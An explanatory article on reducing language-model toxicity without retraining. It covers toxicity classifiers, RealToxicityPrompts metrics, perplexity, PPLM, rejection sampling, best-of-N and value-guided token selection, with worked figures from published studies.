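# Controlling language model toxicity by reward-guided resampling, and what it costs in fluency

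## What do toxicity, perplexity and gradient-free control mean?

Reward-guided resampling steers what a language model writes without changing the model. It draws several candidate texts, gives each a score (the reward), and keeps or copies the ones that score best. If the score comes from a toxicity classifier, a program that rates how likely people are to find a text rude or hateful, resampling can make the output less toxic, or more toxic if someone reverses the sign of the reward. Researchers have done both, because steering towards toxicity is a convenient test of whether a method can reach outputs that a model rarely produces. Resampling may also make the writing worse, and most studies check for that with a number called perplexity.

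### How a language model produces a continuation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax exponentiates these logits and divides each by their total, which yields probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

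$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The program writes by drawing the next token at random from these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. The text it writes after a prompt is called the continuation. Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to many different continuations, which makes it possible to select among them.

Several settings can make sampling less varied. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, often 0.9. All of these settings affect how varied the continuations are, and therefore how toxic the worst continuation is likely to be.

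Most language models in use generate text from left to right, as described above. Diffusion language models instead start from fully masked or noisy text and refine all its positions over many steps.

### What a toxicity score measures

Most of the research takes its definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit developed to score online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also separately scores insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and a few other attributes, but studies of language models usually report the general toxicity score.

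The definition of toxicity depends on how people react to a text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out that the judgement varies with the raters, their cultural background and the context they infer, and that toxicity covers only one kind of harm. For example, a model would not count as toxic if it described one group slightly less favourably than another across thousands of texts that were each polite.

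The score runs from 0 to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier that produces it as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, then calibrated by isotonic regression. This calibration fits a never-decreasing curve from the network's raw outputs to the frequencies in labelled data, so about seven in ten texts with a score of 0.7 should be toxic if they are like the comments in that data. The service's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute, in this case toxicity.

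A toxicity score measures how confident the classifier is that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5. Welbl and colleagues make this point in a footnote, but it matters for selection by score. If the reward is the classifier's score, the procedure ranks texts by that confidence, and a mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a subtle and much more hurtful remark.

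By convention researchers call a text toxic when it scores 0.5 or more, the point at which the classifier rates it as more likely toxic than not. Gehman and colleagues checked the scores against their own reading. On 100 human-written web documents they found 88% pairwise agreement, and on 100 texts by GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, they found 80%. Later authors tend to cite the first figure, though the second is the relevant one for machine-written text. (The classifier also has biases, for example against text that mentions minority identities.)

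### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Researchers need a common set of prompts to compare models, and they still use the set that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. Gehman's team took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored each sentence with the Perspective API, and sampled 25,000 from each of four equal bands of toxicity. They sampled by band because only around 2% of the documents in the collection were toxic, so an ordinary sample would have contained few difficult prompts. They then cut every sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as a prompt.

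The dataset's size is commonly rounded to 100,000 prompts. The published breakdown adds up to slightly less, with 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study with GPT-2, gives the total as 99,442.

For each prompt the standard protocol draws 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and scores them all. Write $s_{j,i}$ for the score of the $i$-th continuation of prompt $j$, and $J$ for the number of prompts. The two metrics are

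$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_{i\le 25}s_{j,i}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{J}\,\#\{\,j:\max_{i\le 25}s_{j,i}\ge 0.5\,\}$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 toxicity scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic.

GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones, with toxicity probabilities of 0.48 and 0.88. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, had almost the same results on non-toxic prompts (0.52 and 0.50). Both metrics are computed over 25 continuations per prompt, so they can be high even when a single continuation is rarely toxic. If every non-toxic prompt had the same chance $q$ of a toxic continuation on each draw, the chance of at least one in 25 would be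 $1-(1-q)^{25}$, which reaches 0.48 when $q$ is only about 2.6%. The metrics therefore describe the worst case over repeated use, which matters for a product with millions of users, but not how often a single text is toxic. They also depend on the number of draws, so the same model will get lower figures in a study that takes 3 or 10 continuations per prompt than in one that takes 25.

Gehman and colleagues also identified about 1,200 prompts for which each of the five unmodified models they tried produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Later researchers often test only on a "challenging" subset of about this size.

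The GPT-2 figures are now old. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports metrics with the same two names for more recent open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.35 on non-toxic prompts and 0.84 on toxic ones, with toxicity probabilities of 20% and 99%. The version that Meta tuned to follow instructions had 0.22 and 0.56, with probabilities of 3% and 63%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

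These numbers can't be compared with the 2020 ones to measure progress, because Zhang and colleagues used prompts from a different benchmark, DecodingTrust, and describe their metrics loosely. They define toxicity probability as an average score in per cent, but an average of 99% is impossible when the maximum is 0.84, so they must have computed something else. Comparisons within the study are still possible, and they show that instruction tuning helps a great deal on innocuous prompts and less on toxic ones.

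The help also doesn't always last. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with "reasoning" versions, which developers train further to work through problems step by step. It used 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured the expected Perspective score of the final output, averaged over models. With a neutral instruction, the instruction-tuned models averaged 17.7%, and models given supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces averaged 41.9%. The gap was wider when the instruction expressly forbade toxic content, at 13.5% against 40.9%. The paper uses one baseline average for training routes that started from different models, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise.

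Much less is known about the leading commercial models. Kini and colleagues also reviewed developers' technical reports and marked toxicity as untested in the reports for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, among others.

### Perplexity, and its two uses

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to some language model. It is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token, where the surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

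$$\text{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61. Their average is about 1.50, and the perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 4.5. (Equivalently, the product of the four probabilities is 0.0025, its inverse is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is about 4.5.) The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four or five tokens. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model, and the lowest possible value is 1.

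A single improbable token can raise perplexity a lot. If the last probability in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.2, perplexity would rise from 4.5 to nearly 17. The effect is much smaller in a long text, but many toxicity experiments use continuations of only 20 tokens.

Papers on toxicity control report perplexity in two quite different ways, and sometimes do not make clear which.

One approach is to have an outside model, the evaluator, compute the perplexity of the text that the controlled system has written. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used GPT to score text from its successor, GPT-2, and reported an average perplexity of 39.9 (standard deviation 35.9) for the unmodified model. Other studies use GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 series, as the evaluator. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and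 Kalogerias, 2026) uses a larger model from the same family as the one being tested, and reports a perplexity of 4.1 for text from an unmodified GPT-2 Large. The two figures aren't comparable, because the later study sampled at a temperature of 0.1, where GPT-2 writes very predictable text, and used different prompts and a different evaluator. Perplexities of generated text can be compared within one experiment but hardly ever between experiments. They also may not match human readers' judgments.

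In the other use, the modified model scores text that people wrote, and perplexity shows whether the modification has damaged the model's general grasp of language. Gehman and colleagues ran this check on several modified versions of GPT-2, using a test set of web text. The perplexities were between 18.1 and 19.0, compared with 18.0 for the original. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) also uses perplexity this way, measuring it on WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and measuring toxicity on the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts.

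Welbl and colleagues did something similar after training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on strictly filtered data, and they split the human text by its toxicity. They report loss, which is the average surprise before taking the exponential. Loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic ones, where perplexity therefore more than doubled. Part of that second rise is surely the intended effect of the filtering. A model that assigns toxic sentences a low probability will have a high perplexity on them, so it would be odd to count the whole rise as damage.

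This second use is almost useless for methods that select among samples, and Welbl and colleagues show why mathematically. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The filtered distribution then gives any text at least $\varepsilon$ times its original probability, so the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most $-\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $n=100$, the bound is 0.046, which is an increase of less than 5% in perplexity. A filter could therefore reject 99% of texts on a harmless topic with only this small effect on perplexity. When a study of resampling reports perplexity, the informative figure is the evaluator's score on the selected text.

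### Where gradients come in

A gradient is the set of derivatives of a quantity with respect to many adjustable numbers. It gives the direction in which to change those numbers to raise or lower the quantity. Training a neural network means repeatedly computing gradients and using them to adjust the network's numbers in small steps. Toxicity control methods differ in when they use gradients, if they use them at all.

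Some methods retrain the model's weights. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of their web collection. The toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic ones. Training on the most toxic documents instead raised it to 0.77 and 0.96. All the gradient computation happens before anyone uses the model, and generating text takes no more compute than before. But every new model and every new definition of toxicity requires another round of training.

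The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues leaves the weights alone and computes gradients while the text is being written. As a language model generates, it stores internal vectors for all the tokens so far, and later predictions depend on the past only through this store, $H_t$. PPLM shifts the store by a small amount $\delta$ before each new token. A one-layer classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that the text has the desired attribute $a$, here being non-toxic. A backward pass through the network then gives the gradient $v$ of that probability's logarithm with respect to the shift, and PPLM moves the shift along it:

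$$v=\nabla_{\delta}\log p(a\mid H_t+\delta),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\gamma$ controls how far the formula normalises the gradient's length. After 3 to 10 steps, the model recomputes its probabilities from the shifted store, and the program draws a token. On their own, these steps would soon produce text that scores well on the classifier but makes no sense. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions and draw each token from a weighted geometric mean of the old and new probabilities.

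In the PPLM paper's own test, steering away from toxicity cut the share of toxic texts after adversarial trigger phrases from 63.6% to 4.6%. After plain one-word prompts that name an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

Gehman and colleagues tested several methods on RealToxicityPrompts and found PPLM the strongest of those that leave the model's weights unchanged, with toxicity probabilities of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts and 0.49 on toxic ones. But PPLM took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so they ran it on a tenth of the prompts and drew only 10 continuations for each instead of 25. The worst of 10 continuations is less toxic on average than the worst of 25, so some of PPLM's lead must come from the smaller sample. Welbl and colleagues later applied PPLM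 to their own standard model and saw a smaller drop, from 0.44 to 0.25 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.76 on toxic ones.

Gradient-free control uses only samples and their scores during generation, without computing derivatives. Examples include resampling and a simple filter that draws texts until one passes. These methods are practical because the scorer can be a black box. The Perspective API, for example, returns only a number, so nobody outside the company can run a backward pass through it, but anyone with access can rank texts by that number.

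Saglam and Kalogerias' method sits near the border. They want the gradient of a continuation's toxicity $\Phi$ with respect to $X$, the vectors that represent the prompt, and they estimate it by trial and error. They add small random perturbations $U_i$ to the prompt vectors, generate a continuation for each, score it, and average:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

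The number $\mu$ sets the size of the perturbations. Directions that raised toxicity get a positive weight and directions that lowered it get a negative weight, so a step against $g$ should reduce toxicity. The procedure follows a gradient in a sense, but it is gradient-free by the definition above because it takes no derivative through the model or the classifier.

"Gradient-free" means that a method uses no gradients at generation time, though its scorer may have been trained with them. Saglam and Kalogerias describe their method in the title as detoxification without learning, and they train nothing new, but the Perspective classifier that supplies $\Phi$ is a neural network that its makers trained with gradients on a large body of labelled comments. Saglam and Kalogerias also list PPLM in their table of earlier methods as needing no learned auxiliary module, although Dathathri and colleagues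 had to train its one-layer toxicity classifier on a public dataset of labelled comments. Nearly all gradient-free methods for toxicity rely on a trained classifier somewhere and inherit its errors.

The same classifier can support both gradient-based and gradient-free control. Dathathri and colleagues used their classifier's gradient to push the model's internal state. They also used its score to rank several finished samples and keep the best, which requires no backward pass.

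## How does choosing among finished texts reduce toxicity?

The simplest gradient-free control method samples several complete continuations of a prompt and picks one by its score. Because it relies entirely on variation among the samples, it works only if the model sometimes writes an inoffensive continuation. A program can then keep sampling until it gets one.

### Rejection sampling, best-of-N and importance resampling

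Rejection sampling draws a complete continuation, scores it, and returns it if the score meets a set threshold. Otherwise it discards the text and draws again. If a share $w$ of the model's continuations pass, this takes $1/w$ draws on average. The number of draws has no upper limit, so the program can run for a very long time on a prompt with hardly any passing continuations.

Best-of-N draws a preset number $N$ of complete continuations, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward. It always returns a text, even when all $N$ are toxic.

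Importance resampling also draws a fixed number of texts but leaves the final choice partly to chance. Each finished text $x$ gets the weight $\exp(\lambda r(x))$, where $r(x)$ is its reward and $\lambda$ is a number the user sets. The program then redraws from these texts with probabilities proportional to their weights. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a basic way to steer a diffusion model, and it works the same way for a left-to-right model.

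Suppose a model has written four continuations with toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90, and the reward is minus the score. The chance that each one comes out is then:

| Toxicity score | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | Best-of-4 | λ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 51% | 73% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 40% | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 25% | 9% | 0.1% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 0% | 90% |

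The last column shows the same procedure steering towards toxicity.

### The reward-tilted distribution

With more and more draws, importance resampling approaches a particular distribution over texts, the reward-tilted distribution:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{p(x)\exp(\lambda r(x))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\exp(\lambda r(x))$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's own probability for the text, and $Z$ is the average weight, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z$ exactly because it is an average over every possible text, but resampling only needs the ratios between weights.

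The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the model's own probabilities. At $\lambda=0$ the model's distribution is unchanged. If two texts are equally probable under the model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other at $\lambda=5$ and 7.4 times as likely at $\lambda=20$. A value of $\lambda$ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward, and values from different studies are rarely comparable.

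The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far a new distribution $q$ has moved from the model's distribution $p$, averages the logarithm of $q(x)/p(x)$ over texts drawn from $q$. The exponential form is justified because, for positive $\lambda$, the tilted distribution maximizes average reward minus $1/\lambda$ times this divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target distribution, but it changes the model's weights.

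Often the user only wants a text to pass or fail. Give passing texts a reward of 0 and failing texts a reward of minus infinity. For any positive $\lambda$ the weights are then 1 and 0, and $Z$ is simply $w$, the share of the model's texts that pass:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\begin{cases}p(x)/w & \text{if } x \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ fails}\end{cases}$$

Rejection sampling produces exactly the model's own distribution restricted to passing texts. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability of generating a passing text $x$, and $w$ the probability that a draw passes. Then $x$ is returned on the first draw with probability $p(x)$, on the second with probability $(1-w)p(x)$, on the third with probability $(1-w)^2p(x)$, and so on, for a total of $p(x)/w$. Since $w$ is the same for every passing text, one that was twice as likely as another before filtering still is afterwards. The filter only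 selects among texts the model generates, which is a good reason to expect little harm to fluency, as long as passing texts are about as fluent as failing ones.

A finite penalty makes failing texts less likely without ruling them out. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, it multiplies the odds of a passing text by $e^\lambda$. If 10% of a prompt's continuations pass, $\lambda=5$ raises that share to 94%.

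### Four draws with a perfect classifier

Suppose the program samples four independent continuations of a prompt and keeps the least toxic, using a classifier that never makes a mistake. If 10% of the prompt's continuations are toxic, all four samples are toxic with probability $0.1^4$, or once in 10,000 times. If 90% are toxic, the probability is $0.9^4$, so the method fails 66% of the time. Reducing that failure rate below 1% would take 44 samples.

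The amount of computation also depends on the prompt. A program that stops at the first passing text, or after four draws, makes 1.1 draws on average for the easy prompt and 3.4 for the hard one.

An average toxicity rate can hide this difference. If prompts are split evenly between the two kinds, the model is toxic 50% of the time overall, and best-of-4 still returns a toxic text for 33% of requests. If every prompt instead had a toxicity rate of 50%, best-of-4 would fail only 6% of the time. A filter's success therefore depends heavily on how many prompts produce toxic text almost every time.

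### A test-time filter on a 1.4-billion-parameter model

Welbl and colleagues tested this kind of selection to reduce toxicity, using rejection sampling with best-of-4 as a fallback. Their program draws a continuation from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and scores it with a separate toxicity classifier. It returns the text if the score is below 0.01 and otherwise draws again, up to four draws in total. If none of the four passes, it returns the one with the lowest score.

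The classifier was a version of BERT, an older language model built to analyse text rather than generate it. Welbl and colleagues trained it on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, to predict the share of annotators who found each comment toxic. They used the Perspective API only for evaluation, so that the filter would not optimise the scores used to judge it. This makes the result more credible, although both classifiers were trained on online comments and may share some errors. The threshold of 0.01 is far stricter than the usual 0.5, so the filter presumably discards many harmless texts.

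For comparison, the team trained three more models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They also combined the approaches with each other and with PPLM, the gradient-based method. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations.

| System | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
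| Test-time filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Training data below 0.2 (85% of documents kept) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Training data below 0.1 (57% kept) | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Training data below 0.05 (22% kept) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Training data below 0.05, plus test-time filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PPLM plus test-time filter | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The test-time filter reduced toxicity more than even the strictest training filter in all three settings. Training each model on filtered data took about five days on 128 Google TPU cores, while the test-time filter needed only a small classifier. However, the test-time filter can require up to four times as much computation for each continuation, whereas training filters add none during generation.

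Combining the two reduced the figure for toxic prompts from 0.31 to 0.08. The arithmetic of independent draws makes a large gain like this unsurprising. If better training data lowers the toxicity rate on a difficult prompt from 90% to 60%, the chance that four draws all fail drops from 66% to 13%. Adding PPLM as well made almost no further difference to this metric. (The PPLM rows also rest on only a tenth of the prompts.)

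Still, 0.31 is much higher than a perfect classifier would leave if all the toxic prompts were alike. In that case, a toxicity probability of 0.87 over 25 continuations would mean that about 8% of texts were toxic, and four draws would almost never all be toxic. The filtered output corresponds to about 1.5% toxic texts, hundreds of times the rate at which all four draws would be toxic. Some of the excess must come from prompts that make nearly every continuation toxic, and some from texts that BERT accepted but Perspective scored as toxic. The published figures don't separate these two causes.

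Stopping at twenty tokens can also cut off the last word, leaving a fragment that looks like an obscenity. Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated the test with up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences. The filter lowered the toxicity probability from 0.86 to 0.29 on toxic prompts, from 0.37 to 0.02 on non-toxic prompts, and from 0.12 to 0.00 without a prompt. Human raters found the filtered text less toxic on average, and about as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered text.

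### How far best-of-N moves from the model

Best-of-N doesn't produce exactly the reward-tilted distribution, but there is a simple formula for how far it can move from the model. Rank every text by the share $u$ of the model's texts that it beats on reward. For an ordinary draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. The highest-ranked texts therefore become $N$ times as likely as before, and with $N=4$ a text in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected texts gives the KL divergence:

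$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\,\ln\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for $N=4$, 1.20 nats for $N=8$, and only 5.9 nats for $N=1000$. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The proof assumes independent draws from the model, a different reward for every text, and a finite number of possible texts. If no text has a probability above $\delta$, the true divergence is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ below the formula's value. For $N=4$ and texts no likelier than one in a million, the difference is at most 0.000024 nats, so the formula is practically exact for varied, open-ended writing.

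The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when the model has only a few likely answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally probable outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N almost always returns the better one when $N$ is large, but the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. They find a similar discrepancy on real prompts with one obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?"

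A pass/fail reward also keeps the divergence well below the bound if the program breaks ties at random. In the example with a perfect classifier and four draws, the divergence is about 0.10 nats for the prompt with 10% toxic continuations and 0.22 for the prompt with 90%, compared with a bound of 0.64.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way. Beirami and colleagues say this proof also covers continuous outputs, such as those of some diffusion models.

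A small divergence doesn't guarantee good text. Suppose 10% of a model's continuations are garbled and the classifier gives garbled text the best scores. Best-of-4 would then return garbled text 34% of the time while staying within the bound. The bound limits how much damage a bad reward can do with a given $N$, but the reward determines whether there is any damage.

Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-N with rejection sampling, which reaches a high reward with fewer draws on average but drifts further from the model. They use the win rate, the chance that the selected text has a better reward than a fresh draw from the model (ties count half). For best-of-N the win rate is at most $N/(N+1)$, so at most 80% for four draws. A rejection sampler that accepts the 40% of texts with the highest reward also reaches 80%, and needs only 2.5 draws on average. But its divergence from the model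 is $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats, compared with at most 0.64 for best-of-4.

### Why rare targets defeat the method

Best-of-N can make a text at most $N$ times as likely, so the same limit applies to any kind of text. If 1% of continuations are acceptable, best-of-4 returns an acceptable one about 4% of the time.

Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured how much computation this takes when steering towards toxicity. They used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and began each story with "Once upon a time, there was a". They accepted each finished story with a probability equal to the classifier's toxicity score raised to a power $\beta$. The accepted stories are exact samples from the reward-tilted distribution, with the logarithm of the toxicity score as the reward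 and $\beta$ as $\lambda$.

| β | Share of draws accepted | Draws per accepted story | Mean toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.99% | about 100 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.06% | about 1,700 | 0.913 |

At $\beta=1$, the accepted stories were still mostly mild. Each low-scoring story has only a small chance of acceptance, but there are so many that they make up much of the output. At $\beta=10$, a story with a score of 0.5 has about a one in a thousand chance of acceptance, while one with a score of 0.95 has a 60% chance. The accepted stories were then reliably toxic and no more similar to each other than ordinary stories, but the program discarded well over a thousand stories for each one it kept.

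*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives another indication of how much computation sampling can take. It estimates how often the same small model writes toxic stories, rather than steering the model away from them. To get a reference value by plain sampling, it drew 1,048,576 stories per estimate, 73 times the budget for the more elaborate methods it compared.

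A better rule for picking among the finished texts would not remove the need for many draws. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a lower bound for every method that can only draw complete texts from the model and look at their rewards. In some cases where the target makes certain texts $M$ times as likely as the model does, any such method needs on the order of $M$ draws (up to logarithmic factors) to come close to the target's win rate, even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

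Steering away from toxicity is therefore usually easier than steering towards it. For most prompts, inoffensive text is common, so a few draws are enough to avoid toxicity. Steering towards toxicity usually means searching for something rare, as does steering away from it on the worst prompts. A method that barely works for steering towards toxicity may still be a good filter against it.

### Getting by with fewer draws

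Best-of-N takes $N$ times as much computation as generating one text, plus $N$ calls to the classifier. The texts can be generated in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer, but whoever runs the model still pays for all $N$, most of which are discarded.

One way to save is to stop when further draws are unlikely to be worth their cost. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each draw as a box that costs $c$ to open and contains a random reward $v$. The best policy is to stop as soon as a reward reaches the threshold $\tau$ at which the expected improvement from one more draw equals its cost:

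$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,v-\tau)\right]=c$$

For example, if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8 and the program needs five draws on average. In practice, the distribution of rewards differs from prompt to prompt and nobody knows it beforehand, so the program of Kalayci and colleagues estimates the threshold as it goes and errs on the side of drawing more. It matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer generations. The tests used two sets of prompts for general assistants and rewarded overall quality, not low toxicity. This is a guess, but the savings might well be larger for toxicity, since many prompts give a harmless text on the first draw.

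To help choose a fixed $N$, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, show how to estimate the value of best-of-N for many $N$ from one shared pool of samples. Their estimator uses the ranks of the scores and doesn't need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. They tested it on synthetic data and school mathematics problems.

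A larger $N$ can make results worse when the classifier makes mistakes. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) finds that, for a difficult prompt where most candidates are bad, the chance of accepting a bad one grows with the number of candidates. If every continuation is toxic and the classifier wrongly passes 5% of them, at least one gets through in 19% of cases with four draws and in 56% with sixteen. The paper proposes drawing candidates in small batches, with a pass mark that adapts from batch to batch.

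Sriraman and Block propose a different remedy: draw $N$ texts and return a random one from the best $N/M$. With $N=100$ and $M=10$, that is one of the top ten. As $N$ grows, the result approaches the model's own distribution restricted to its best tenth by reward, which is also what rejection sampling gives with a pass mark at that level. Extra draws then make the selection more accurate without pushing it further toward extreme rewards, where the classifier is most likely to be wrong.

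Sriraman and Block also respond to an earlier analysis in which Huang and colleagues found best-of-N suboptimal. Huang's team judged methods by average true reward, whereas Sriraman and Block use win rate and find that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The disagreement matters less for toxicity if each text simply counts as toxic or not, because the two measures are then equivalent, and Huang's team had already found well-tuned best-of-N optimal for rewards with only two values. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice because their variant still requires the user to choose $M$.

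Finally, a program can save computation by abandoning bad candidates before they are finished. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) starts many continuations, scores them partway through, and stops the unpromising ones. It reports large speed-ups over ordinary best-of-N, but notes that partial scores probably predict final scores better for some prompts than for others. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025), a score after a third of the text was enough to rank solutions to mathematics problems reliably. Toxicity may be harder to predict. An early score can catch a continuation that has already turned abusive, but a classifier that judges only the words so far cannot anticipate a slur at the end of a polite text.

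## How can a reward choose the next word or the next passage?

A program that selects among finished texts wastes the computation used to generate the ones it rejects. Steering each word as the model writes would waste less, but the program would then have to score unfinished text. Toxicity classifiers are usually trained on complete comments, and the start of a sentence often doesn't show whether the rest will be toxic. "You are such a", for example, could lead to a compliment or an insult. To choose the next word well, the program must estimate how the whole text is likely to turn out.

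### The value of an unfinished text

The ideal estimate has an exact definition. Take the text so far, $x_{\le t}$, and imagine the model completing it again and again. Each completed text $x$ has the weight $\exp(\lambda r(x))$ that defines the reward-tilted distribution. The value function is the logarithm of the average weight:

$$V(x_{\le t})=\ln\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\lambda r(x))\mid x_{\le t}\right]$$

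For a finished text the value is simply $\lambda r(x)$. With a pass/fail reward, $e^{V}$ is the probability that the model's completion will pass.

Choosing tokens by this value gives exact samples from the tilted distribution. At each step the program multiplies the model's probability for every candidate token by the exponential of the value that the extended text would have, then rescales the results to add up to one:

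$$p_\lambda(x_t\mid x_{<t})=p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\frac{\exp V(x_{\le t})}{\exp V(x_{<t})}$$

Multiplying these probabilities over a whole text cancels the intermediate values, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is the tilted distribution, $p(x)\exp(\lambda r(x))/Z$. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result and calls the exponential of the value the optimal "twist".

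Suppose two next words are equally likely, and 90% of the model's completions pass after one of them but only 30% after the other. The program should pick the safer word with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

Checking each word as it is drawn can require far less sampling than checking only complete passages. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, where only strings without a c pass. A string of 20 letters passes with probability $(2/3)^{20}$, so rejection sampling needs about 3,300 complete strings to find one that passes. With the exact value function, the program can reject each c as soon as the model draws it, and needs only about 30 letters in total.

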